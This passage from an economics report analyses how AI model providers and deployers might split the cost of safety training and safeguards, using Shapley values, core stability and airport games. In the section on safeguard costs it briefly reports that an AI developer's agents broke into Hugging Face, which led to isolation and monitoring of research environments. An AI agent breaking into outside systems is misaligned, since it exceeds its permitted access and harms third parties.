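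### What could make the prediction wrong

Qian and colleagues describe a source of income that Tsoy's provider lacks. Deployers often pay to fine-tune a model on the provider's machines, usually according to the amount of data. A provider that did more safety training itself would lose some of these fees because its customers would need less fine-tuning, so it might invest even less than Tsoy predicts.

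Some providers may invest more, because they care about something other than profit or because accidents damage their reputation. Anthropic presents itself as a company with a safety mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that is right, a forecast based on profit alone would be too low for Anthropic. It is hard to say by how much, or whether this willingness would survive shareholder pressure.

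In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability for accidents between the provider and the deployers doesn't change investment, because the provider passes its share back to the deployers through higher fees. Adding new liability on top of what deployers already bear can raise investment if training prevents most of the accidents, but it also makes the whole business less profitable.

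Competition between providers has a similarly limited effect. A deployer that can switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model, can negotiate a lower fee. But the fee still rises by the same fraction of any saving from safety training, so Tsoy expects the provider to invest as much as before. This result holds only if switching is difficult. If deployers could switch freely, providers would undercut each other until none made a profit.

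The largest gap in Tsoy's model is that it covers only everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophes. It therefore can't be used to predict what a provider would spend on keeping its agents inside a test environment or preventing the theft of its weights. It also assumes that deployers are alike and that none can drive the others out of business.

### How a weak safety standard can backfire

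A different economic model is less reassuring about what happens when the provider spends too little. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) studies a provider that develops an AI model and a deployer that improves it further. The two agree how to divide the revenue before either invests. In one example, the provider brings the AI model's performance to 21, the deployer raises it to 25, and the provider receives 20 of the 25 in revenue while the deployer receives 5. When there are several possible deployers, each either improves the AI model, sells it as it is or stays out of the market.

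Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added minimum safety standards to this game. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute. The provider brings safety to *s*₀ and the deployer raises it to *s*₁. Revenue equals *r* times the final level of safety, and the provider receives a fraction δ of it:

Provider's profit = δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

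Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms always divide revenue equally. Without any standard, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. The provider also finds it best to invest 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose that a regulator sets a safety standard of 0.45 for the finished product, which is below its current level, and holds only the deployer responsible. The provider can then invest nothing and rely on the deployer to reach 0.45 alone. The provider's revenue falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.225, but its costs fall from 0.0625 to zero. The deployer still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market, and safety drops to 0.45.

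| | Provider invests | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The middle row applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to a revenue split that stays equal. Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 then lowers safety. In the paper's example, the standard is 0.49, and the firms renegotiate the split once they know about it. The provider's share of revenue rises to about 88%, it invests slightly less than before, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

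Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard will backfire under any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share. The range of harmful standards is narrower when the provider's share is small, and runs only from 0.45 to 0.5 when the provider receives a fifth of the revenue. Standards also backfire in their simulations with a second attribute, performance, mostly when the standard is just below the unregulated level and applies mainly to the deployer.

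In the last row of the table, both firms have to meet a demanding standard, safety doubles, and both earn more. An informal promise could not have produced this outcome, because the deployer would gain by investing less once the provider had invested. Laufer and colleagues conclude that both firms would be willing to pay for a rule that bound them. A contract might have the same effect if a court could enforce it and somebody could measure safety well enough to tell whether each firm had complied.

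In the middle row, the standard lowers the deployer's payoff by 0.165 and raises the provider's by only 0.0375. If the deployer paid the provider 0.1 to invest its original amount, both would be better off than under the standard alone, and safety would return to 0.5. The game does not allow such a payment, but a cost-sharing scheme could.

### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a standard below the deployers' target changes nothing and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment, so standards do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from the other model to that model's quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

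Judging from the equations, a more specific reason seems to be how a deployer reacts when the provider cuts back. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated deployer always adds 0.25. If the provider invests nothing, safety falls to 0.25 and the provider loses half its revenue, which gives it a reason to invest. A standard of 0.45 removes much of that reason by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers make up the shortfall even without a standard, up to their target, so a standard below that target gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

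This difference also affects what a scheme can achieve. A contribution to the provider's training mostly saves deployers money if they would otherwise fill the gap themselves, but it makes every product safer if each deployer adds a fixed amount regardless. Real deployers probably fall somewhere in between. A travel agency can replace some missing safety training quite cheaply, but it will eventually run out of useful examples, and each further improvement will cost more. A scheme's designer could ask deployers what they did when their provider last released a safer model. If they cut their own testing and training, Tsoy's model describes them better.

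### Whether businesses pay more for safer models

In both models, the provider invests because safety brings in money. There is no direct evidence that business customers pay more for a safer model when everything else is equal. The available market data and surveys are consistent with that possibility, but also with other explanations.

The best data on prices come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied usage on Microsoft's cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses buy access to many models. Models with open weights cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet they account for less than 30% of the tokens. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, still puts the price gap at about 90%. Buyers of closed models are paying for something that the intelligence scores don't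 measure. It could be safety, but it could equally be speed, reliability, customer support or habit.

Demirer and colleagues also estimate that a 1% rise in price reduces use by slightly more than 1% in the short run, though they call the estimate preliminary. A provider that raised its prices to pay for safety training would then collect no extra revenue, unless its customers noticed the improvement and valued it. How easily customers could leave is less clear. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once, but Demirer and colleagues, in a later and broader study, found that most firms concentrate their use on one model and seem to be experimenting with the others.

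More expensive models seem to behave more safely. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that can operate software tools, sorted models into four price tiers. The six models in the top tier, which cost more than $2.28 per million tokens, had the lowest median rate on the benchmark's behavioural measure of harm. But expensive models tend to be better at most things, so a customer may pay for a more capable model and get a safer one as a side effect. *Lumen-bench* treats the pattern as descriptive and warns against reading price as a measure of investment in safety.

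Surveys of buyers give mixed evidence. In Salesforce Ventures' *AI Pricing*, 59% of buyers named security and privacy risk as a barrier to adopting AI, more than named any other. But a barrier can stop a sale without making anyone willing to pay a premium, and privacy is only loosely related to whether a chatbot gives bad advice. G2's *Proof Before Premium* asked 581 people what justifies spending on AI, and 64% said efficiency, 31% a measurable financial return, and 5% better accuracy and quality. Safety was not a separate category, though G2 counts reduced risk as one form of business return. According to G2, buyers would examine a 20% premium closely but not rule it out. Both companies have a commercial interest in the market, so their figures deserve some caution.

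Providers do at least advertise safety as worth paying for. Anthropic tells business customers that its safety measures mean fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. It quotes a product manager at the software company GitLab, who praised Claude for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors" but also for generating accurate code. Fortune put the heading "Safety leads to sales" on part of its profile of Anthropic. It is plausible that safety helps sales, especially to banks and hospitals, but Anthropic's models also sell because they are good at programming. Safety could also reward a provider by winning it more customers at the usual price, which would not show up as a premium.

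An experiment could separate safety from these other qualities. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which consumers chose six times between two hypothetical AI plans, or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether people reviewed the conversations or the company trained on them, and in whether the answers contained sponsored content. Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much more people would pay for each feature. A scheme's designer could offer deployers a similar choice between models with different prices and failure rates in testing. But deployers may exaggerate their interest in safety when no money is at stake, and play it down if they suspect the results will determine their contributions.

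## Writing down the cost game and computing each firm's share

Suppose the designer has rough figures for what each firm would lose and for what the provider would spend without a scheme. To divide the bill, the designer also needs to know what each firm could have achieved without the others. A cost game lists, for every possible group of firms, the lowest total the group would pay if its members planned their precautions together and got no outside help. Economists call such a group a coalition, and the group of all firms the grand coalition.

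*Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, journal version 2023) probably has the most useful version for supply chains. Its examples are food contamination and data breaches, but the arithmetic works equally well for a faulty AI model.

### What each firm can pay for

A firm in this model can pay to remove its intrinsic risk and to guard its links to partners. The price of guarding a link may vary by partner. To be secured, a firm has to remove its own risk and guard every link to a partner that has not removed its own. Otherwise, it is unsecured and bears its expected penalty.

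The developer of the medical app might remove its own risk by testing its code and the instructions it gives the model, and might guard the link with a filter that catches invented doses. In the cost game, every precaution is all-or-nothing and fully effective. This is optimistic, since LiteLLM was attacked again after tightening its security.

A group that plans on its own must also assume something about what the firms outside it will do. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan compare several assumptions. In the most cautious, the worst case, the group expects outsiders to take no precautions. A deployer on its own therefore expects an unsafe model and has to choose between guarding against it and bearing the penalty. This assumption is reasonable if the provider would not install the safeguard unprompted, but much too pessimistic if it would.

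### One provider and three deployers

The following example has one provider that supplies three identical deployers. Risk passes only from the provider to the deployers, and the deployers pose no risk to each other. (The numbers are illustrative annual amounts, and neither they nor the calculations based on them come from Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan.)

| | Cost of removing its own risk | Cost of guarding against the model | Expected penalty |
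|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 60 | none | 30 |
| Each deployer | 10 | 25 | 50 |

If the firms act separately, the provider accepts its penalty of 30, because the safeguard would cost it 60. Each deployer spends 10 on itself and 25 on guarding against the model, because the total of 35 is less than a penalty of 50. Together, the four firms pay 30 + 3 × 35 = 135.

If the firms plan together, the provider installs the safeguard for 60 and the deployers no longer need their guards. Each deployer still spends 10 on itself, so the total is 90 and they save 45.

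The saving depends on how many deployers take part:

| Deployers planning with the provider | Group's cost without the safeguard | Group's cost with the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 135 | 90 | 45 |

The safeguard costs the provider 60 but spares it a penalty of 30, so the deployers must contribute at least 30 to make it worthwhile. One deployer saves only 25, which isn't enough. Two deployers save 50 between them, which leaves a surplus of 20 to share, and the third adds another 25. Deployers without the provider save nothing, since none of them can implement the safeguard.

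### Finding the cheapest plan

With four firms, it is easy to check every plan by hand, because each firm is either secured or unsecured and there are only 16 combinations. With 40 firms, there are more than a trillion. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan avoid this search by turning the question into a minimum-cut problem, a standard network problem that has fast solution methods.

The problem can be pictured as water flowing through pipes from a source to a drain, where each pipe has a price for cutting it. The aim is to stop the flow at the lowest total cost. In the example, a pipe runs from the source to each firm, and cutting it costs that firm's penalty. Another runs from each firm to the drain, and cutting it costs whatever the firm would spend to remove its own risk. A pipe also runs from each deployer to the provider and costs 25 to cut.

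Any set of cuts that stops the flow separates the firms into two groups. Firms still connected to the source are secured. Water reaches them, so the designer has to cut their pipes to the drain, which represents paying for their precautions. Firms cut off from the source are unsecured, and the cost of cutting them off is their penalty. If a deployer is secured and the provider isn't, water can still run from the deployer to the provider and out through the drain. The designer then also has to cut the pipe between them, which costs 25 units and represents paying for the deployer's guard.

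Cutting all four pipes to the drain costs 60 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 90, and no other solution is cheaper. Leaving only the provider unsecured costs 30 + 3 × (10 + 25) = 135, the same as when the firms act separately. For a smaller group, the designer uses the same method but treats every firm outside the group as unsecured, and adds the cost of guarding against that firm to the precaution costs of each member it supplies.

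### Dividing the bill so that nobody gains by leaving

A division of the bill is in the core if no group of firms would pay less by leaving and planning on its own. In the standard notation, which Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, also use, *v*(*S*) is the cost to a group *S* on its own, *N* is the set of all the firms and *x*ᵢ is firm *i*'s share. The shares are in the core if

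Σ *x*ᵢ over all firms = *v*(*N*), and Σ *x*ᵢ over the firms in *S* ≤ *v*(*S*) for every group *S*

The first condition makes the shares cover the whole bill, and the second keeps any group from being overcharged.

An overall saving does not guarantee that such a division exists. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025), a paper on allocating bank risk, points out that firms have a reason to join together when their joint cost is lower than the sum of their separate costs. But suppose that three firms would each pay 10 alone, any two would pay 14 together, and all three would pay 24. Joining together saves them 6 in total. To keep any pair from leaving, each pair must pay no more than 14, so all three can pay no more than 21. That leaves 3 of the bill unpaid, so the core is empty.

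The trouble in that example arises because the second firm to join adds 4 to the bill and the third adds 10. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that this can't happen in their model under the worst-case belief, because a firm never adds more to the cost by joining a larger group than by joining a smaller one. Mathematicians call such a cost function submodular. In the running example, a deployer adds 35 if only the provider is there, 15 if one other deployer has already joined, and 10 if two have.

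This property guarantees that the core is not empty. If the firms join one at a time, in any order, and each is charged the cost it adds when it joins, no group pays more than it would on its own. For example, if the provider joins first, the charges are 30, 35, 15 and 10, which add up to 90. The provider and the last deployer together pay 40, less than the 65 they would pay on their own, because the last deployer adds less cost to the larger group than it would to the provider alone. The same reasoning applies to every other group and every other order.

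However, this division charges the first deployer 35 and the last 10, although they differ only in their place in the queue. The first deployer gains nothing from the scheme, so it would want a different order.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value removes the advantage of a good place in the queue by averaging over all the possible orders. With *n* firms, firm *i* pays

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

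where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain firm *i*, and |*S*| is the number of firms in the group. The second bracket is what the firm adds to the group's cost. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group arrives before the firm.

Four firms can arrive in 24 orders. The provider is equally likely to find zero, one, two or three deployers already there, and in those cases it adds 30, 30, 10 and −15 to the total cost. The last figure is negative because three deployers alone would pay 105, and the provider's arrival lowers the total to 90. The provider's share is the average of the four figures, 13.75.

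A deployer adds 35 to the total cost in 14 of the orders, 15 in four and 10 in six, for an average of about 25.42. It spends 10 of this on itself and pays the other 15.42 to the provider. The three deployers' payments come to 46.25, and the provider covers the remaining 13.75 of the safeguard's cost. Compared with acting separately, the provider saves 16.25 and each deployer saves 9.58.

No group could do better by leaving, at least under the worst-case belief:

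| Group | Pays under the Shapley value | Would pay on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 13.75 | 30 |
| One deployer | 25.42 | 35 |
| Two deployers | 50.83 | 70 |
| Three deployers | 76.25 | 105 |
| Provider and one deployer | 39.17 | 65 |
| Provider and two deployers | 64.58 | 80 |
| All four firms | 90 | 90 |

Many other divisions would also pass this test. In the example, the core contains every division in which each deployer pays the provider between 0 and 25 and the three payments total at least 30. One deployer could pay nothing while the other two paid 15 each, and this would still be in the core because the provider and the other two deployers could do no better by excluding the free-rider. Being in the core is therefore a fairly weak requirement, since it prevents any group from being overcharged but allows a firm to free-ride.

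The case for the Shapley value over these alternatives is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms together. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides the energy used by AI requests that are processed together, lists them. The shares must add up to the total cost. Interchangeable firms must pay the same. A firm that never adds any cost must pay nothing. The shares for two separate games must add up to the shares for the two combined, so a designer can divide the costs of data filtering and testing separately or together with the same result, provided that those costs really are separate.

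Additivity is the hardest of these conditions to defend as fair. Márkus and colleagues describe Young's alternative, which replaces additivity and the no-cost condition with a requirement that a firm's share depend only on the cost that firm adds to each group. A deployer may find this easier to accept, because its bill stays the same if a competitor's costs change in a way that doesn't affect what the deployer itself adds.

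Equal treatment may cause more arguments in practice, because two deployers with the same three numbers pay the same share even if one is a start-up and the other is a large bank. But a large firm will often have a higher penalty and a more expensive guard, which can raise its share.

### The less the provider has to lose, the less it pays

The Shapley value starts from the losses that firms actually bear, and nothing in the calculation reflects who caused the fault. This works in the provider's favour. Its penalty of 30 is half the cost of its safeguard, so the deployers have to make up the difference before there is any saving to divide. Changing only that penalty gives quite different shares:

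| Provider's penalty | Saving for the four firms | Each deployer's payment to the provider | Provider's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 21.25 | −3.75 |
| 30 | 45 | 15.42 | 13.75 |
| 60 | 75 | 12.50 | 22.50 |

The top row matches Tsoy's assumption that the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no loss of reputation. The deployers then pay it 63.75 for a safeguard that costs 60, so it profits from repairing its own model. Deployers could reasonably object, even though the scheme leaves each of them 3.75 better off. A designer who thinks the provider should pay more because the fault began there has to choose another division from the core, or make the provider liable for more of the harm before calculating the shares.

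The bottom row has a different problem, because the formula assigns each deployer a payment of 12.50 for a benefit it would have received for free. A provider with a penalty above 60 would install the safeguard without being asked, but the formula relies on the worst-case belief that a provider outside the group does nothing. Before using the formula, a designer should check that the provider would not install the safeguard on its own.

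No row includes harm to the public that the firms don't pay for. If the safeguard cost 110, the four firms would pay 140 with it and 135 without it, so they would reject it even if it spared the public a loss of 50.

### Calculating the shares for many firms

The calculation becomes simple when every firm's penalty is high enough that it would rather pay for all its own precautions than go unsecured. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan derive a direct formula for this case. Each firm pays

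its own precautions + ½ × (what it would spend on guarding against its partners) − ½ × (what its partners would spend on guarding against it)

The halves come from the order in which the firms arrive. In half of the orders, a given deployer arrives before the provider and adds 25 to the bill for its guard, which the provider removes when it arrives. In the other half, the provider arrives first and the deployer doesn't need the guard. On average, the deployer pays 12.50 for the link and the provider gets 12.50 off. Each deployer therefore pays 10 + 12.50 = 22.50 in total, and the provider pays 60 − 3 × 12.50 = 22.50, as in the bottom row of the table above. A designer could work this out for thousands of firms in a spreadsheet.

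With lower penalties, there is no such shortcut. In the base example, the safeguard becomes worthwhile only when the deployers in the group would otherwise spend more than 30 on guards. If every deployer has a different guard cost, calculating how often a group passes that threshold means finding which combinations of costs add up to more than 30. This resembles the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem in which the task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan use subset-sum to prove that computing the Shapley value in their model is hard in general.

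The number of groups also grows very quickly with the number of participants. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* gives 255 groups for 8 participants and about 4.3 billion for 32. In that paper, each group requires a separate run on a graphics processor. The security game needs only one minimum-cut calculation per group, but billions of them would still take a long time.

There are at least two practical ways around this. The designer can group deployers with similar costs into classes, so that only the number of deployers from each class matters. One provider and 30 deployers in three classes of ten would then need 2,662 calculations instead of about two billion. Alternatively, the designer can average over randomly drawn orders, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* discusses this method for banks. In the base example, 10,000 random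 orders would usually put a deployer's share within about 0.2 of the exact figure.

An error of that size hardly matters when the penalties are guesses. If the provider's true penalty were 20 instead of 30, its share would fall by 5, and if it were 40, its share would rise by 3.75. The evidence on most penalties is too weak to rule out errors of 10, so the designer's time is better spent on improving the inputs.

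### Splitting the cost like a runway

A simpler rule works when risk flows in only one direction. *Interdependent security games in a unidirectional network* (2024) studies networks that branch out from a single source, as a pipeline does. A disruption can begin at any point and harms the user there and everyone downstream. Each user therefore has a reason to invest upstream as well as at its own site.

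The exact calculation multiplies the chances of avoiding a disruption at each point, and it usually has no simple solution. The paper adds the chances of disruption instead. If two points have a 2% and a 3% chance of failing, the exact chance that at least one does is 4.94%, and adding gives 5%. With chances of 20% and 30%, the two answers are 44% and 50%. The simplification is therefore more accurate for rare break-ins than for a chatbot's everyday mistakes.

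Once the chances can be added together, the designer can treat each point separately, both in deciding how much to spend there and in dividing the cost. If every user also stands to lose the same amount, the Shapley value is as easy to compute as in the airport game, the best-known example of this kind of cost-sharing.

In the airport game, planes of different sizes share a runway. They all need the first stretch, but only the larger ones need the rest. The planes that need a given stretch split its cost equally. Márkus and colleagues give an example in which one plane needs a runway that costs 5 and two others need one that costs 8. The first plane pays a third of 5, or 1.67. Each of the others pays the same 1.67 plus half of the additional 3, for a total of 3.17.

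Márkus and colleagues confirm that these charges equal the Shapley value and are always in the core, and they show that the same is true when the network branches. Their main case is an irrigation ditch, and they refer to an earlier study of a real one in Montana. The farmers who receive water through a section of the ditch split its cost equally, so a farmer's bill does not depend on the cost of sections that carry no water to that farm.

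In the base example, the rule splits the provider's cost of 60 equally among all four firms. The provider pays 15, and each deployer pays 25, which is 15 plus 10 for its own precautions. These amounts are very close to the exact Shapley shares of 13.75 and 25.42, and the simple rule is much easier to explain to a deployer's finance department.

Adding a fine-tuner to the chain shows how the rule works with more than one upstream firm. Suppose one of the three deployers fine-tunes the model for medical language, and another builds the medical app on the fine-tuned version. The third, a travel agency, still uses the provider's model directly. The fine-tuner now spends 24 on testing, which protects both the fine-tuner and the app developer.

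| | Provider's safeguard (60) | Fine-tuner's testing (24) | Own precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Fine-tuner | 15 | 12 | 0 | 27 |
| App developer | 15 | 12 | 10 | 37 |
| Travel agency | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 |

If the fine-tuner's testing cost twice as much, the travel agency would pay nothing extra, which seems right. The app developer's bill is harder to defend. It is the largest of the four because the developer is at the end of the longest branch, although app developers are often the smallest firms in the chain.

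The app developer might also have a cheaper alternative, because it can sometimes install a filter instead of paying for safeguards upstream. If a filter costing 25 would catch the faults of both the provider and the fine-tuner, the developer could protect itself for 35, so it would refuse to pay 37. The airport game has no equivalent of guarding a link, since a large plane can't take off without the first stretch of runway, and so the game's guarantee that nobody gains by leaving does not cover this case. A designer who uses the runway rule should therefore compare each firm's bill with what the firm would spend on protecting itself, and cap the bill if necessary.

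The equal split also depends on every user having the same amount at stake. The medical app can lose far more from an invented dose than the travel agency loses from bad advice about a cancelled booking. *Interdependent security games in a unidirectional network* finds that the core still contains the Shapley value when losses are unequal, but the shares are then no longer equal.

### What to count as the cost of a safeguard

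So far, we have taken the provider's safeguard cost of 60 as given. Real safeguards combine engineering work, computing and lost time, and only some of that should be charged to deployers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's measures in unusual detail. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and early signs emerged that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI rebuilt much of its research environment. It isolated the programs that its models write and run, restricted their internet access, and extended its automated monitoring. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the account on August 18. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier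 research" but gives no total.

Much of this spending protects people other than OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff use a model internally, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Once customers have the model, further measures protect against misuse and bad behaviour on a large scale. Deployers benefit most clearly from the last stage, and probably from the testing in the middle one, since they buy the model that was tested. They have little reason to pay for isolated research environments, which mainly protect outsiders like Hugging Face. The designer should leave such costs out of the cost game, along with anything the provider would have spent without the scheme.

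Costs that grow with use need different treatment from one-off costs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, though this varies a lot. The figure comes from the company's internal work and may not apply to customers' traffic. If the same rate applied, a deployer whose requests cost $1 million to process would add about $200,000 in monitoring costs, regardless of which other firms took part. The Shapley value assigns such a cost entirely to the firm that adds it, so the provider can bill each deployer for its own monitoring, and the firms need to negotiate only over the fixed costs.

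Delay is the hardest item to price. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), TIME's report on the pause, describes a shift of resources towards safety, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI had also decided to slow Astra's release. Neither decision has an obvious price. Suppose a new model would earn its provider $1.2 billion in profit over a year, and a safeguard delays it by two weeks. If a successor replaces the model on a fixed date, the provider loses two weeks of profit, or about $46 million. If the whole schedule moves back, the provider earns the same profit two weeks later, which at an interest rate of 10% costs it about $4.6 million, plus whatever business it loses to competitors in the meantime. Both figures are defensible, although the first is ten times the second.

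The choice affects everyone's share. If delay adds 20 to the safeguard's cost in the base example, the total rises from 60 to 80. Each deployer's payment to the provider rises from 15.42 to 18.75, and the provider's net cost rises from 13.75 to 23.75. The safeguard is no longer worthwhile for the provider and only two deployers, so all three deployers must join to produce any saving. If the total cost exceeds 105, even the full group would do better without the safeguard.

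A provider also has a reason to exaggerate its costs. If the true cost is 60 but the provider reports 80, it collects 56.25 from the deployers instead of 46.25. Deployers could check an invoice for computing or staff time, but they have almost no way to check a claim about the profit a model would have earned if it had come out two weeks earlier. The provider may also have delayed the model partly for its own reasons, as OpenAI did when it decided its research environment was not secure enough.

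Deployers also have delay costs. An app developer that has planned a product around the new model loses sales while it waits, and a competitor that uses a different provider may gain them. These losses belong with the deployer's own costs and reduce what it would be willing to contribute. A reasonable starting point would be to share the fixed costs that the provider can document and leave each firm to bear its own losses from delay. An exception might be a safeguard that the deployers asked for, knowing it would delay the release. Before that work begins, when nobody yet knows how long it will take, the firms could agree on a price for each week of delay.

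## Testing whether firms would join and stay

In the running example, the Shapley value charges the provider 13.75 and each deployer 25.42, and no group of firms could do better by leaving. That result assumes the worst-case belief, under which a deployer that leaves expects a faulty model and pays 35, including 25 for its own filter. If the deployer can see that the provider has installed the safeguard anyway, it doesn't need the filter and pays only 10.

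### When outsiders can see the safeguard

*Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* covers both private and public information. The worst-case belief applies when information is private, so that a firm outside any group knows only its own costs and precautions. When information is public, every firm can also see the others' costs and precautions. The cheapest plan for the whole network is the same in both cases. But Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that with public information the grand coalition is not always stable, because in some networks no division of the cost keeps every firm in.

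Their proof is an example with one supplier and two customers. The supplier loses nothing from a failure, and removing the fault would cost it 10. Each customer spends 10 on its own precautions and would spend another 20 guarding against the supplier's fault if it remained. Either customer would save money by paying for the supplier's fix alone, so a customer that leaves the group knows that the other will keep paying. Each customer can therefore leave and still get full protection for 10, while the supplier can leave and pay nothing. The group's total bill is 30, but it can collect at most 20 without giving some member a reason to leave.

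The running example has the same problem. A deployer that leaves pays 10 as long as the other two continue, and the provider bears a penalty of 30 if it leaves. For the three deployers and the provider together, these amounts add up to 60, but the bill is 90. However the firms split the bill, at least one would therefore pay more than it would by leaving.

Public information weakens the group in two ways. When precautions are private, a deployer has to join to learn that the provider has fixed the fault and that it doesn't need to buy a filter. Once the fix is public, outsiders can avoid buying the filter too. They can also free-ride with confidence, because they can check that the others are still paying. In the three-firm example, publishing only the supplier's and one customer's costs and precautions is enough to make the other customer leave. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove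 that once public information has made the grand coalition unstable, adding more never makes it stable again.

AI deployers are probably closer to the public case. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require model developers to disclose certain information, though to different audiences. A travel agency can also test a new model on a few hundred awkward questions about cancellations. Keeping safeguards secret would make the group more stable but defeat much of the purpose, since outsiders would keep paying for filters they no longer need. As a milder option, the provider could share its detailed test results only with contributors. Outsiders would then have the safer model but less evidence that they could drop their filters.

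### Two payers are enough

If one of the three deployers leaves, the provider and the other two have a joint bill of 80, and the Shapley value charges the provider 23.33 and each remaining deployer 28.33. Both deployers are worse off than before, but neither will leave. If one did, the other's saving of 25 could not cover the provider's shortfall of 30, so the provider would drop the safeguard and the deployer that left would pay 35.

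The four firms together still spend 90, so the departure wastes nothing, but it shifts 15.42 of that spending from the deployer that left to the other three firms. The number of payers needed stays at two however many deployers there are. With ten deployers, two would pay the provider 18.33 each and the other eight would pay nothing.

In *Not It*, McEvoy proves a general version of this result for identical contributors to a public good. The only coalition that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join is the smallest one that is worthwhile for its members. In any larger coalition, a member can leave without causing it to collapse.

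Which two deployers end up paying is another matter. Each would prefer to be a free-rider, and McEvoy points out that, in theory, they should race to opt out. A firm that refuses early and publicly leaves the cost to those that haven't decided yet. If the three deployers have to decide at the same moment, without talking, they may end up with no safeguard at all. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each joins with a probability of about 46%. At least two of them join, and the safeguard goes ahead, only about 45% of the time. (This is an illustrative calculation from the running example, with the Shapley value dividing the bill among whoever joins.)

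Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, treat this as a general objection to the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. They argue that bargaining includes only those who have chosen to take part. In their model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient outcome. Furusawa and Konishi (2011), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, address the same problem by proposing a "free-riding-proof core", a version of the core that allows people to choose not to contribute.

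People seem to cooperate somewhat more than the theory predicts. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment, the outcome fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory implied, particularly in larger groups. It is unclear how far this applies to companies, since a purchasing department that has to justify every payment may be less generous than a volunteer in a laboratory.

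### A rule that needs only direct contracts

Even a deployer that is willing to pay may find its Shapley share hard to check. Suppose a second deployer joins a group made up of the provider and one other deployer, which makes the safeguard worthwhile. The second deployer adds 15 to the total cost: 10 for its own precautions and 60 for the safeguard, minus the provider's penalty of 30 and the first deployer's filter of 25. Its share therefore depends partly on what the first deployer would spend on a filter. If that filter cost 27 instead of 25, the other deployers' shares would each fall by about 0.17. The amount is trivial, but a travel agency would need its competitors' private cost figures to verify the bill.

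Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan call a division of costs bilaterally implementable if each firm's share is a sum of amounts, each depending only on the costs of that firm and one direct partner. Each pair of direct partners can then agree on its own payment. The Shapley value is often not bilaterally implementable when a firm's decision to secure itself depends on several partners at once, as the provider's does here.

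Their alternative, the agreeable allocation, averages over only some of the orders in which the firms could join. The construction proceeds in rounds:

1. Admit every firm that would secure itself even if it acted alone.
2. Admit every firm that would be worth securing if it joined those already admitted.
3. Repeat the previous step until all the firms are in. If it stops earlier, the allocation does not exist.
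4. Charge each firm the cost it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders that respect the rounds.

Every firm is secured as soon as it joins, so a newcomer never changes whether an earlier member protects itself. The cost a newcomer adds therefore depends only on its own figures and those of its direct partners.

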